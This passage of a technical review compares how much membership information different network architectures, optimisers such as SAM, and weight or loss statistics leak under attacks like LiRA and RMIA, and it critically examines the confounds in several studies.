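Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attacked several architectures on CIFAR-100 in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*. The table shows two of their attacks. The first sets a confidence-based threshold for each class. The second, RMIA, is related to LiRA and compares a record's likelihood ratio with those of other records. "Pretrained" networks started from weights trained on ImageNet.

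| Network | Training accuracy | Gap (points) | Threshold attack, accuracy | Threshold attack, TPR at 0.1% FPR | RMIA, accuracy | RMIA, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 99.98% | 38.0 | 82.0% | 7.8% | 77.3% | 10.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.98% | 38.0 | 82.3% | 8.0% | 72.8% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 99.99% | 18.5 | 58.2% | 1.1% | 65.9% | 0.0% |
| Swin-T, pretrained | 98.85% | 13.6 | 67.9% | 2.4% | 62.4% | 2.9% |

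In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a pretrained Swin-T leaked much less than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. This is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found, but it does not test their finding, because only Swin-T was pretrained and its generalisation gap was 24 points smaller. Chen and colleagues used a pretrained Swin-T because it performed poorly when trained from scratch.

The pretrained ResNet-50 is a fairer comparison, but the ranking depends on the attack. The threshold attack was almost 10 points more accurate on Swin-T, while RMIA was 3.5 points more accurate on the ResNet. A third attack, which predicts a separate threshold for each record, was 65.2% accurate on Swin-T and 72.6% accurate on the ResNet. The ResNet's gap is also about five points larger. These results neither confirm nor refute the finding that Transformers leak more.

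VGG-11 and ResNet-50 are both convolutional networks, with the same training accuracy and the same test accuracy to two decimal places. At the strict false-positive rate, RMIA found 2.4 times as many members in VGG-11 as in ResNet-50, but the threshold attack found almost the same number in both. Using the more successful attack for each network reduces the ratio to 1.3. The choice of attack can therefore account for much of an apparent difference between architectures.

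### Recurrent networks that leak more than Transformers

The ranking of Transformers also depends on what they are compared with. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. In a feed-forward network, such as a Transformer or a ResNet, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. *On the Privacy Risks of Deploying Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yang, Gohari and Topcu, 2023) compared the two kinds at nearly equal parameter counts and found that recurrent networks leaked more in all three tasks tested.

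For French-to-English translation, a recurrent network with 3.21 million parameters and a Transformer with 3.23 million had similar scores on both training and validation data. The attack was more accurate on the recurrent network. This is further evidence against a simple link between attention and leakage, although the recurrent network also used attention.

On CIFAR-10, a recurrent image classifier leaked more membership information than a ResNet-101 of almost the same size, even though its generalisation gap was smaller. Their learning rates differed tenfold, so architecture may not be the only cause.

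In the third task, the size of the gap depended on the measure. Yang and colleagues trained small recurrent and feed-forward agents to navigate maps of four rooms. Both earned about the same reward on training maps as on new ones. But the recurrent agent reached the goal in about 20 steps on training maps and 35 on new maps, while the feed-forward agent took about 35 on both. The reward depended only slightly on the number of steps, so it barely reflected this difference.

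The difference in attack accuracy narrowed with longer training. Early on, the recurrent networks made more certain predictions on members than the feed-forward networks did, while both made about equally certain predictions on validation data. The feed-forward networks later caught up. The difference may therefore be partly because recurrent networks fit their training data sooner.

### CodeBERT and recurrent networks for code

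Liao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models*, compared three networks that predict whether a piece of code has a security flaw: CodeBERT, a Transformer pretrained on source code and its documentation, and two recurrent networks, a BiLSTM and a BiGRU. The attacker trained either a fully connected or a convolutional network on the outputs of a shadow model. The table gives AUCs.

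| Attacker's information | Attack network | BiLSTM | BiGRU | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss only | Fully connected | 0.634 | 0.469 | 0.726 |
| Loss only | Convolutional | 0.778 | 0.468 | 0.716 |
| Raw scores, confidence and loss | Fully connected | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Raw scores, confidence and loss | Convolutional | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that CodeBERT leaks more when the attacker sees only the loss, and they attribute this to its large capacity and attention. But the convolutional attack has a higher AUC on the BiLSTM than on CodeBERT, and both loss-only attacks are about 61% accurate on all three networks. When the attacker sees more than the loss, the attacks are nearly perfect on every network, so their results can't be used to rank the networks by leakage.

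The comparison would be weak evidence about architecture even if the ranking were consistent, because Liao and colleagues neither matched nor reported generalisation gaps. They also fine-tuned the pretrained CodeBERT for 10 passes, but trained the recurrent networks for up to 100 passes using fixed word vectors and a different learning rate and batch size.

The near-perfect AUCs are also hard to believe, because every AUC in the table depends on loss values that are probably wrong or based on a different definition of loss. Liao and colleagues report a median loss on members of 5.85 for the BiGRU and 6.63 for CodeBERT. With the usual logarithmic loss, the networks would typically have given the correct answer a probability of less than 0.3%, yet both classified code with high accuracy.

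## The same architecture trained with a different optimiser

Zhang and colleagues changed the architecture and kept the training recipe fixed. *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Kim, Agiollo and colleagues, 2026) instead compares identical networks trained with ordinary SGD and with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser that usually improves test accuracy. The networks trained with SAM leaked more membership information, even though they made fewer mistakes on new data.

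### Flat minima and the SAM update

A minimum of the training loss is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and sharp if the loss rises steeply. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance ρ in some direction raises the loss by about ½aρ², where a is the curvature in that direction. With ρ = 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.01 if the curvature is 2 and by about 1 if it is 200.

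SGD tries to minimise the loss L(w) at the current weights w. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) tries to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of them. *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (2025) splits this objective into the ordinary loss and a penalty on sharpness:

L(w) + [max L(w + ε) − L(w)], with the maximum over all ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so each update approximates it in two steps.

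1. **Uphill.** Compute the gradient g at w and move a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, to w′ = w + ρg/‖g‖.
2. **Downhill.** Compute the gradient at w′, go back to w, and take an ordinary descent step from there using the new gradient.

The usual argument for flat minima is that the loss surface for new data is similar to the training one but slightly shifted, so weights at the bottom of a wide valley stay near the bottom, while weights in a narrow one may end up partway up the side. This is only an intuition. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that on some convex problems SAM ends at a sharp minimum even though a flat one exists, and that SAM can generalise poorly.

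In Kim and colleagues' networks, SAM found flatter minima than SGD. On CIFAR-100, the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in all directions, was 84 for SAM and 308 for SGD.

### SAM compared with SGD

Kim and colleagues used a 16-layer Wide ResNet (WRN-16-8) for the CIFAR images and a four-layer fully connected network for Purchase100 and Texas100. The table shows results for the offline versions of LiRA and RMIA, which need only shadow models trained without the record being tested.

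| Data | Optimiser | Test accuracy | LiRA, AUC | LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | RMIA, AUC | RMIA, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SGD | 92.3% | 0.541 | 4.1% | 0.694 | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | SAM | 93.1% | 0.587 | 7.0% | 0.727 | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SGD | 67.7% | 0.762 | 16.9% | 0.868 | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SAM | 69.1% | 0.778 | 19.4% | 0.877 | 18.9% |
| Purchase100 | SGD | 76.5% | 0.529 | 0.1% | 0.687 | 1.7% |
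| Purchase100 | SAM | 77.4% | 0.537 | 0.1% | 0.702 | 1.9% |
| Texas100 | SGD | 46.9% | 0.569 | 0.8% | 0.748 | 3.6% |
| Texas100 | SAM | 49.2% | 0.617 | 2.6% | 0.788 | 5.6% |

SAM has the higher AUC in all eight comparisons and the higher TPR in seven, with one tie. The size of the difference varies a lot. On the image data, SAM raised TPR by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7, similar to the factors of 1.2 to 1.5 between architectures in the closest comparisons so far.

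The generalisation gap cannot easily explain this on the CIFAR data, but it might on Texas100. SAM's test accuracy was 0.8 to 2.3 points higher, so its gap was smaller unless its training accuracy was higher by even more. That is unlikely on the CIFAR data, which wide networks usually fit almost completely. It is quite possible on Texas100, where RMIA's accuracy was 67.4% with SGD and 69.8% with SAM. A gap attack would score 75–77% there if training accuracy were 100%, so these networks had probably not fitted their training data completely, and the SAM version may have fitted more of it.

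The stopping rule is another possible confound. Kim and colleagues kept the version of each network with the highest validation accuracy, and longer training increases leakage. If SAM networks reached their best accuracy later, part of the difference in leakage would come from the extra training.

They repeated the comparison on ResNet-18 and on InceptionV4, a larger convolutional network. The last two columns give the accuracy of the best of several simple attacks, most of which compare the model's output with a threshold.

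| Data | Network | Test accuracy, SGD | Test accuracy, SAM | Attack accuracy, SGD | Attack accuracy, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 96.2% | 57.9% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | InceptionV4 | 94.3% | 95.8% | 61.6% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 78.4% | 78.7% | 74.3% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | InceptionV4 | 77.4% | 79.6% | 77.2% | 80.8% |

The two optimisers give the closest test accuracy on the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, where they differ by only 0.3 points. The attack was still 3.1 points more accurate on the SAM version. Attacks that query the network several times per record gave mixed results.

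### An optimiser that looks for sharp minima

If flatness causes the extra leakage, sharpness should reduce it. Kim and colleagues tested this with an optimiser that subtracts the highest nearby loss, multiplied by a constant, from the ordinary loss. On CIFAR-100, the Hessian trace, a measure of sharpness, rose to 1,557. Test accuracy fell from 80.3% with SGD to 76.1%, and a confidence attack's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 59.7%.

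This result may be weaker support than it looks, because the sharp network had probably also fitted its training data less closely. The gap attack would be 61.9% accurate against a network with 100% training accuracy and 76.1% test accuracy, which is more than any of the four attacks in this comparison achieved. The training objective also discourages a close fit, because it rewards high loss at nearby weights. A smaller gap between training and test accuracy could therefore explain much of the drop in leakage. ASAM and GSAM, two variants of SAM, avoid this problem and mostly gave the same result as SAM, with slightly better test accuracy and slightly more leakage than SGD.

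### Atypical examples

Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that SAM learns more from atypical training records. They measured each training image's memorisation score and its influence on each test image, which is how much training on it raises the model's chance of classifying the test image correctly.

With SGD, the most influential training images were a narrow group with the highest memorisation scores. SAM relied on a wider group, with scores of roughly 0.6 to 0.85. Kim and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-100 test images by how evenly this influence was spread across training images. Classifying a white tiger, for example, may depend on a single near-duplicate in the training set, while classifying an ordinary yellow tiger does not depend on any one image. SAM's accuracy gain over SGD came mostly from the atypical images, and SGD was very slightly better on the most typical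 ones.

This is good evidence about why SAM is more accurate, but weaker evidence about leakage. The average memorisation score over the training set equals the expected generalisation gap, so if both optimisers fit the training data equally well, the more accurate SAM network must have a lower average score. A general rise in memorisation therefore cannot explain the leakage, and SAM can memorise some records more only if it memorises others less. That shift could still help LiRA, which is best at finding highly memorised records.

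The groups also differ between the two optimisers. Of the 1,924 test images in the most atypical group under SGD, only 1,116 were in the corresponding group under SAM.

### A theorem about variance

As a second explanation, Kim and colleagues argue that SGD networks make more variable predictions on non-member images, and that some of these predictions are as confident as those on members, which makes members harder to pick out. SAM reduces this variance, so members stand out more.

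To prove a version of this, they return to linear regression with more parameters than records, where Tan and colleagues' blind attacker compared the spread of predictions on members and non-members. SGD corresponds to the minimum-norm solution. For SAM, they use the exact fit θ that minimises

θᵀ(I + ηΣ)θ,

where I is the identity matrix, Σ is the covariance matrix of the features in the population, and η sets how much weight flatness gets. The extra term penalises coefficients on features that vary widely.

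They prove that, for small enough η and under mild conditions, this strictly reduces the variance of predictions on new records. Predictions on members stay the same because both solutions match every label. At any threshold, an attacker who flags predictions far from zero therefore finds just as many members with fewer false alarms.

In the earlier example, the single training record has two features of 1 and a label of 2, and the minimum-norm coefficients are 1 and 1. If the first feature has variance 4 across the population, the second has variance 1, and both average zero, predictions on new records have variance 5. With η = 1, the coefficients become 0.57 and 1.43, and the variance falls to 3.35. The prediction on the member is 2 in both cases. If the features are normally distributed, the share of non-members with predictions at least 2 away from zero falls from 37% to 27%.

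The theorem follows from its assumptions, but SAM would not show the assumed preference for flatness in this model. SAM uses only the training loss, which in linear regression with squared error has the same curvature at every set of weights, so no exact fit is flatter than another. Also, every gradient SAM computes is a weighted sum of the training records' features, as in ordinary gradient descent, so if both methods start from zero and reach an exact fit, they reach the same one. In the example, SAM would also return 1 and 1.

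The proof explains why lower variance on new records would help an attacker, but it doesn't establish that SAM lowers that variance. Kim and colleagues link SAM to less variable confidence on unseen images, which makes the explanation plausible for deep networks. Like Tan and colleagues' result, the theorem covers only attackers who do not use the correct label.

### Experiments in which SAM leaks less

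Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*. They trained a WRN-28-2 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs with SGD and with SAM, with all other settings the same, and ran LiRA at regular intervals. For each image, they estimated LiRA's true-positive and false-positive rates across many models. They counted how many images moved from a safe state (both rates below one third) to a highly vulnerable one (a true-positive rate above two thirds and a false-positive rate below one third). The share that moved between checkpoints peaked at 2.7% with SGD and 0.9% with SAM. At the end of training, LiRA did little better than chance on most images in the SAM networks.

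They explain that flat minima reduce the need to memorise individual images. Their measure is much looser than TPR at 0.1% FPR, and with 20 shadow models, only about ten are trained with each image and ten without it. Its value also depends heavily on the rest of the training recipe. In another of their experiments, the same architecture on the same data peaked at 13.9% when they trained it for 400 passes with a different optimiser, AdamW.

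Network size might explain why the two results differ. Kim and colleagues' WRN-16-8 has about 11 million parameters, seven times as many as the WRN-28-2. A large network can fit its training data completely even with SAM, so SAM's only remaining effect is on new images. In a small network, the sharpness penalty may keep the training loss higher, which would reduce leakage. Testing this guess would require training losses for both optimisers at several widths.

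SAM can also help when a developer wants a trained model to forget certain records. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) reports that SAM made such models more resistant to membership inference. Khanna also co-wrote the study that found more leakage with SAM, so the two results reflect different tasks more than a disagreement between researchers.

### Where members and non-members start to look different

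Changing the optimiser affects every layer, but Fang and Kim (2026), in *Decoupling Generalizability and Membership Privacy Risks in Neural Networks*, asked whether only some layers are responsible for leakage. They trained one network on a full training set and an identical one on half of it, so only the first network was trained on the other half. At each stage of the network, they measured the distance between the two networks' internal outputs for the same image. If the distances for the two halves have the same distribution, that stage shows no sign of processing members differently.

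On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the distributions matched in the first three stages of every ResNet from 18 to 152 layers and separated in the fourth. In ATM, a Transformer-like design, they separated from the third stage. In VGG networks, the separation began earlier with 19 layers than with 11. Data augmentation made the separation smaller but did not change where it began.

Fang and Kim also trained a simple classifier on the outputs of each stage. Its test accuracy rose through the early stages, then levelled off or fell at about the stage where the separation began. They conclude that generalisation and privacy risk are "separable". In their account, early layers learn features that work on all images, and later layers learn features that work only on the training set because no general ones are left to learn.

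One of their experiments varied model size by changing the number of channels (separate filters) in the last stage of a ResNet-18 from 256 to 2,048. Test accuracy stayed between 52.5% and 55.0%, and the 512-channel version had a training accuracy of 99.98%. If the other versions fitted their training data as well, the gaps between training and test accuracy differed by only about 2.5 points, but the separation grew steadily with the number of channels. Enlarging the feature maps (the grids of outputs from each filter) from 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 instead raised test accuracy by 7 points without increasing the separation much. This suggests that it matters where capacity is added, although the experiment measured the distance between internal outputs rather than the success rate of an attack.

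Finding no separation is weaker evidence than finding one. Two networks can diverge for reasons unrelated to membership, as Cretu and colleagues found when they changed only the batch order, and these differences could hide a small signal in the early stages. An attack trained on each stage's outputs would be a more sensitive test.

### Retraining only the later layers

Fang and Kim turned their finding into a training method, which they call the Privacy-Preserving Training Principle (PPTP).

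1. Train the network normally.
2. Freeze the layers before the separation begins.
3. Reset the remaining layers to earlier values.
4. Retrain those layers with an existing privacy defence.

One such defence is RelaxLoss, which stops the training loss from falling too far. Applied to a whole ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, it cut training accuracy from 99.98% to 79.7%, but test accuracy also fell, from 54.6% to 47.6%. With PPTP, RelaxLoss and a second defence gave higher test accuracy at similar or better privacy, and retraining took fewer than half as many passes. PPTP barely improved a third defence, SELENA. Retraining only the final classification layer did not reduce leakage much, so the membership signal is not confined to that layer.

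PPTP retrains most of a ResNet-18's weights. The fourth stage contains about three-quarters of them, and on CIFAR-100 Fang and Kim had to retrain the third stage as well, which brings the share above nine-tenths. They tested PPTP only with older attacks, such as thresholds on confidence or entropy, and not with LiRA or RMIA, so their results provide little information about the most exposed records.

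A second paper suggests that the two properties are not fully separable. In *Learnability and Privacy Vulnerability Are Entangled in a Few Critical Weights*, Fang and Kim (2026) scored every weight for its importance to accuracy and its contribution to privacy risk. The correlation between the two scores was 0.83 in a ResNet-18 and 0.77 in a vision Transformer (ViT). Part of the correlation arises because both scores multiply a weight by its gradient. Even so, it means that developers cannot simply delete the risky weights, and accuracy collapsed when Fang and Kim tried this.

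Resetting the riskiest 1–10% of weights to their starting values, freezing them and retraining the others worked better. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a defence called CCL, this cut LiRA's AUC from 0.840 to 0.648 and test accuracy by 1.8 points. RMIA's AUC fell only from 0.760 to 0.743, so the apparent gain depends largely on which attack is used.

### When training reverses the ranking of architectures

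A claim that one architecture leaks more than another is incomplete without the training method. In the SAM experiments, InceptionV4 leaked more than ResNet-18 under either optimiser, so architecture had an effect. But on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained with SAM (77.5% attack accuracy) leaked about as much as an InceptionV4 trained with SGD (77.2%).

Fang and Kim's second paper contains a clearer reversal. The table shows RMIA's results on CIFAR-10 for whole networks trained normally and with three defences. Of these, HAMP discourages confident predictions, and CCL changes the loss function so that members' losses vary more.

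| Training | ResNet-18, test accuracy | ViT, test accuracy | ResNet-18, AUC | ViT, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.4% | 56.5% | 0.748 | 0.844 |
| RelaxLoss | 77.1% | 57.2% | 0.666 | 0.729 |
| HAMP | 77.8% | 51.6% | 0.801 | 0.544 |
| CCL | 79.6% | 54.3% | 0.760 | 0.563 |

With normal training the ViT leaks more than the ResNet-18, as the work of Zhang and colleagues would suggest, but this depends on the attack. LiRA had a higher AUC on the ResNet-18 (0.850) than on the ViT (0.829). With HAMP or CCL, the ViT leaks far less than the ResNet-18. The ViT is much less accurate throughout, so the table cannot show which design would leak more at equal generalisation gaps.

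## Causal models and weight spectra as explanations of leakage

Larger networks leaked more than smaller ones in several of the experiments so far, but this doesn't show that size causes leakage. Changing a network's size usually also changes its accuracy, its generalisation gap and how much its outputs depend on the records it trained on, and an attacker could be exploiting any of these. Some researchers have used causal models to try to separate the effects of these factors, while others have looked for a property of the weights or losses that predicts leakage better than the generalisation gap does.

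### Total and direct effects of size

Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2022) begin *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization* with an example of how correlations can mislead. They trained two deep network architectures in several sizes on CIFAR-10 and ran the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues on them. Attack accuracy rose with the generalisation gap across all the networks, but fell as the gap grew within each architecture.

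Such reversals can occur when a third factor, called a confounder, affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Network size is a confounder here because it affects both the gap and attack accuracy. In a larger set of networks, attack accuracy was 47 points higher at the largest gap (91.4 points) than at the smallest (0.7 points). When Baluta and colleagues compared only networks of similar size and averaged the results, the estimated effect of the gap fell to 30 points.

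Estimating the effect of size is a different problem, because part of that effect passes through the gap. Increasing the parameter count from 12,704 to about 1.33 million raised average attack accuracy from 58% to 94%, a total effect of 36 points. With the gap held fixed, the estimated effect was 8 points. Baluta and colleagues rightly warn that the second figure is wrong as a measure of the total effect of size, but it is closer to what matters for comparing models at equal gaps. Taken at face value, the two estimates imply that more than three-quarters of the effect of size passes through the gap.

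However, holding the gap fixed can introduce a new bias. If a large network has the same gap as a small one, something else, such as more training data or an easier task, may have kept its gap down, and that could affect leakage too.

The two sizes also come from different tasks. The smaller, 12,704 weights, exactly matches the smallest MNIST network in the study, which has 784 inputs, 16 hidden units and 10 outputs. The largest MNIST network has about 203,000 weights, so the one with 1.33 million must be a convolutional network trained on CIFAR images. The 36-point effect therefore combines changes in size, architecture and data.

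### How the causal graph works

In their main study, Baluta and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and versions of AlexNet, DenseNet and ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They varied the width of every architecture, the training set size (1,000 or 5,000 records), the loss function, the weight penalty and the learning-rate schedule. They then built a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects.

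1. **Measure.** For each configuration, they trained many networks on separate sets of records and measured accuracy, loss and attack success. They also measured output variance, which is how much the outputs for the same record differ between networks with different training sets.
2. **Add constraints.** Some arrows follow from definitions, such as the one from training accuracy to the gap. Others are impossible. For example, the gap cannot cause the parameter count, because the developer chooses the parameter count before training.
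3. **Search.** An algorithm adds, removes and reverses arrows to find a graph that fits the measurements without being too complicated. It repeats the search on resampled data and keeps the arrows that appear often enough.
4. **Estimate effects.** The graph determines which factors to hold fixed when estimating the effect of another. A linear regression then gives the size of the effect.

The constraints are necessary because different causal graphs can fit the same data. Suppose size affects leakage only through the gap. Once the gap is known, size provides no further information about leakage. The same would be true if the gap somehow caused both size and leakage, so measurements alone cannot distinguish the two graphs.

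Some assumptions are harder to settle, and the estimates can depend on them. For an attack with one shadow model, the estimated effect of the gap is 0.12 if we assume that the distance between the average outputs of members and non-members directly affects the attack, and 0.68 if we assume it doesn't.

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) uses similar methods for a different purpose, to study how including a record in the training set changes the attack's score for that record. An experimenter can randomise whether a record is included, and could also randomise a network's size, but the generalisation gap is harder to study because nobody can set it directly.

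### Cross-entropy and squared error

Baluta and colleagues fitted separate causal graphs for networks trained with squared error and with cross-entropy. The table gives each factor's estimated effect on the accuracy of the attack that uses several shadow models. A zero means the graph contains no causal path from that factor to the attack.

| Factor | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
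| Generalisation gap | 0.29 | 0 |
| Loss gap | 0 | 0.62 (not significant) |
| Parameter count | 0.15 | −0.006 |
| Training set size | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Output variance on non-members | 0.95 | 0.21 (not significant) |

With cross-entropy, the estimated effect of parameter count was between 0.14 and 0.16 for all six attacks in the study, but it was not statistically significant for two. With squared error, it was close to zero for the attack in the table and for a loss-threshold attack. The other four estimates were between 0.11 and 0.18, but none was significant. The estimate of −0.006 suggests that the effect was negligible in this case, although Baluta and colleagues treat it as support for the claim that model complexity affects leakage, since it isn't zero.

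The effects of different factors are hard to compare because each depends on the units in which the factor is measured. For example, the estimated effect of bias (the part of the test loss that remains after subtracting output variance) is 2.86 with cross-entropy, even though no change can raise an accuracy by more than 1. The large figure for output variance therefore doesn't prove that variance matters six times as much as parameter count.

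Output variance is still a plausible link between size and leakage. Its positive effect on attack accuracy suggests that networks whose outputs depend heavily on their particular training set reveal more about that set. Baluta and colleagues instead use variance to measure how closely shadow models resemble the target. If it measured only that, higher variance should make the attack less accurate, because the shadow models would be poorer imitations.

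With cross-entropy loss, output variance rises to a peak and then falls as networks get larger. Baluta and colleagues suggest that this is why leakage can decline beyond a certain size. Their causal graphs use linear equations, which cannot represent a peak, so a single effect of 0.15 could hide a rise in leakage at small sizes and a fall at large ones.

The comparison between loss functions has another confound, because none of the squared-error networks were trained on CIFAR-100. The 91.4-point gap must come from that data set, since a gap that large on ten equally common classes would require a test accuracy below chance. Without CIFAR-100, the gaps among the squared-error networks probably varied much less, which could be why the gap had no effect in the squared-error graphs.

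### Why the graph cannot isolate architecture

Baluta and colleagues varied the architecture and the data set but included neither in the causal graph. The study therefore gives no separate estimate for architecture, and its estimated effect of parameter count includes any differences between MNIST and CIFAR, or between fully connected and convolutional networks, that coincide with differences in size.

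The graphs predicted attack accuracy well in experiments not used to build them, with correlations of at least 0.90, but this does not confirm that their arrows are right. For the attack with several shadow models, the gap alone had a correlation above 0.95 with attack accuracy. This attack behaves so much like the gap attack that it can detect little difference in leakage between models with equal gaps, and the study did not include LiRA.

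### Stable rank

Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, tested whether simple measurements of the weights can predict LiRA's success. One of these is stable rank, which measures how evenly a layer's weight matrix W acts in different directions:

stable rank = ‖W‖²_F / ‖W‖²₂.

The numerator is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The denominator is the square of the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

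The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has a squared Frobenius norm of 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. It stretches the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3), a factor of 3, and stretches no other direction more. Its stable rank is therefore 10/3² = 10/9, or about 1.11. Its ordinary rank is 2, but it acts mostly along one direction. A 2 × 2 matrix that stretches every direction equally has a stable rank of 2.

The idea comes from the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation. Before training, a network's weights are random. According to the theory, successful training gives them a structure in which a few directions are much stronger than the rest. A high stable rank suggests that a layer is still close to random and has spare capacity to memorise records.

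However, stable rank also depends on the size of the matrix. A large square matrix of independent random entries has a stable rank of about a quarter of its width, so before training, a hidden layer with 1,024 units has a stable rank of about 256, and one with 4,096 units has about 1,024. A correlation between stable rank and leakage could therefore largely reflect a correlation between width and leakage.

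### Stable rank and leakage in 44 networks

Preen and Smith trained 44 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and another 44 on Volkert, a table of 58,310 records with 180 features and ten classes. Each set of 44 covers 11 combinations of depth and width, from one to eight hidden layers of 512 to 4,096 units, with two learning rates and with and without a weight penalty. The CIFAR-10 networks have about 2.1 million to 63 million parameters. They trained every network for 100 passes through the training data and ran LiRA with 64 shadow models.

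The next table gives rank correlations with leakage. The log α-norm, another measurement of the weights, combines their overall scale with α, which describes how quickly large values become rare among the squared stretching factors.

| Predictor | CIFAR-10, AUC | CIFAR-10, TPR at 0.1% FPR | Volkert, AUC | Volkert, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation gap | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.54 | −0.34 |
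| Test accuracy | 0.77 | −0.13 | 0.40 | −0.37 |
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.60 | −0.44 |
| Log α-norm | −0.50 | −0.55 | 0.10 | −0.41 |

Stable rank had the strongest correlation with AUC on CIFAR-10, and on Volkert its correlation was slightly stronger than the gap's. At the strict false-positive rate, its correlation with TPR was almost zero on CIFAR-10 and negative on Volkert. On Volkert, networks with a higher stable rank therefore tended to leak more about the average record but expose fewer members with near-certainty.

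The table below gives the share of variation in leakage that each regression model explains, to show how much stable rank explains beyond the generalisation gap. For TPR, Preen and Smith modelled its logarithm and replaced stable rank with the log α-norm.

| Outcome and predictors | CIFAR-10 | Volkert |
|---|---|---|
| AUC: gap alone | 43% | 38% |
| AUC: log stable rank alone | 68% | 32% |
| AUC: gap and log stable rank | 82% | 62% |
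| Log TPR: gap alone | 0% | 9% |
| Log TPR: log α-norm alone | 16% | 7% |
| Log TPR: gap and log α-norm | 19% | 16% |

On CIFAR-10, log stable rank explains about two-thirds of the variation in AUC that the gap leaves unexplained. At equal gaps, the regression predicts that each standard deviation increase in log stable rank raises AUC by about 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on Volkert. This is good evidence that the weights contain information about average leakage that the gap does not. But the gap and the log α-norm explain less than a fifth of the variation at the strict rate.

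Part of the difficulty may be noise in the leakage measurements. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a 0.1% false-positive rate allows only ten false positives. Small changes in the scores of a few non-members can move the threshold and change the measured true-positive rate.

Preen and Smith suggest that stable rank mainly stands in for capacity in these experiments. They did not test parameter count as a predictor, so it's unclear whether stable rank adds any predictive power beyond it. How closely the networks fitted their training data is another possible explanation. The gap on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of 0.62 with training accuracy but only 0.23 with test accuracy, so the networks seem to have differed mainly in fit. A fairer test would compare networks with the same width, training loss and gap but different stable ranks.

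The sample is also small, at 44 networks (four versions of each of 11 designs). Preen and Smith did not check the regressions on new networks or apply the fit from one data set to the other. All the networks are fully connected, so the results may not extend to ResNets or Transformers.

### Predicting leakage from the tail of the losses

Dodd and colleagues base their tail estimate on a model's losses instead of its weights. They count the non-members whose loss is above a threshold that only 0.1% of members exceed.

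Suppose 20% of non-members have losses above the threshold. Members and non-members come from the same population, so about 20% of members would also have been above it if the model had not trained on them. Only 0.1% are, so if training pushed no members above the threshold, it must have moved the other 19.9% below. These are the members that LiRA identifies most easily.

LiRA does not find all of them, and the share it finds depends on how many shadow models it uses. Dodd and colleagues fitted a curve for the ratio of LiRA's TPR to the share of non-members above the threshold. On that curve, the ratio is 0.75 for 128 shadow models and 0.875 for 256, so the predicted TPRs in the example would be 15% and 17.5%.

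They tested the method on 37 combinations of image data set and architecture and compared it with other predictors of LiRA's true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| Predictor | Variation in TPR explained |
|---|---|
| Loss gap | 56% |
| Generalisation gap | 68% |
| RMIA with two reference models | 91% |
| Non-members in the high-loss tail | 94% |

The 94% is not directly comparable with the 19% from Preen and Smith. The networks of Dodd and colleagues range from MNIST to CIFAR-100 classifiers, so their leakage differs widely and is easier to predict. Even the gap explains 68% among these networks, compared with almost nothing among the 44 CIFAR-10 networks. Rankings within a data set are a fairer comparison. On CIFAR-10, the tail estimate had a rank correlation of 0.92 with LiRA's TPR across ten architectures. The log α-norm's correlation was −0.55 across the 44 networks, although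 these were all of one type.

When Dodd and colleagues left out one architecture at a time and used the tail estimate to predict its leakage from the others, the typical error rose only from 3.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Knowing the architecture therefore seems to add little once the distribution of losses is known. Architecture may still matter, but mainly by changing how many difficult records the network memorises. Two networks with the same gap, or the same ratio of test loss to training loss, can differ in how many they memorise, because neither measure captures the shape of the tail.

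The method also worked on checkpoints with gaps from near zero to more than 50 points, but it was less reliable on new kinds of data. Leaving out one image data set at a time raised the error to 6.4 points. The line fitted to images had an error of 9.8 points on text and tabular data, mostly because it overestimated leakage.

It can also fail when a defence such as RelaxLoss makes the losses of members and non-members more alike. There may then be no distinct tail to count, and the AUC of a simple loss-threshold attack is a better predictor. Dodd and colleagues provide a test that uses the shape of the two distributions to choose between the estimates.

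### Screening models before release

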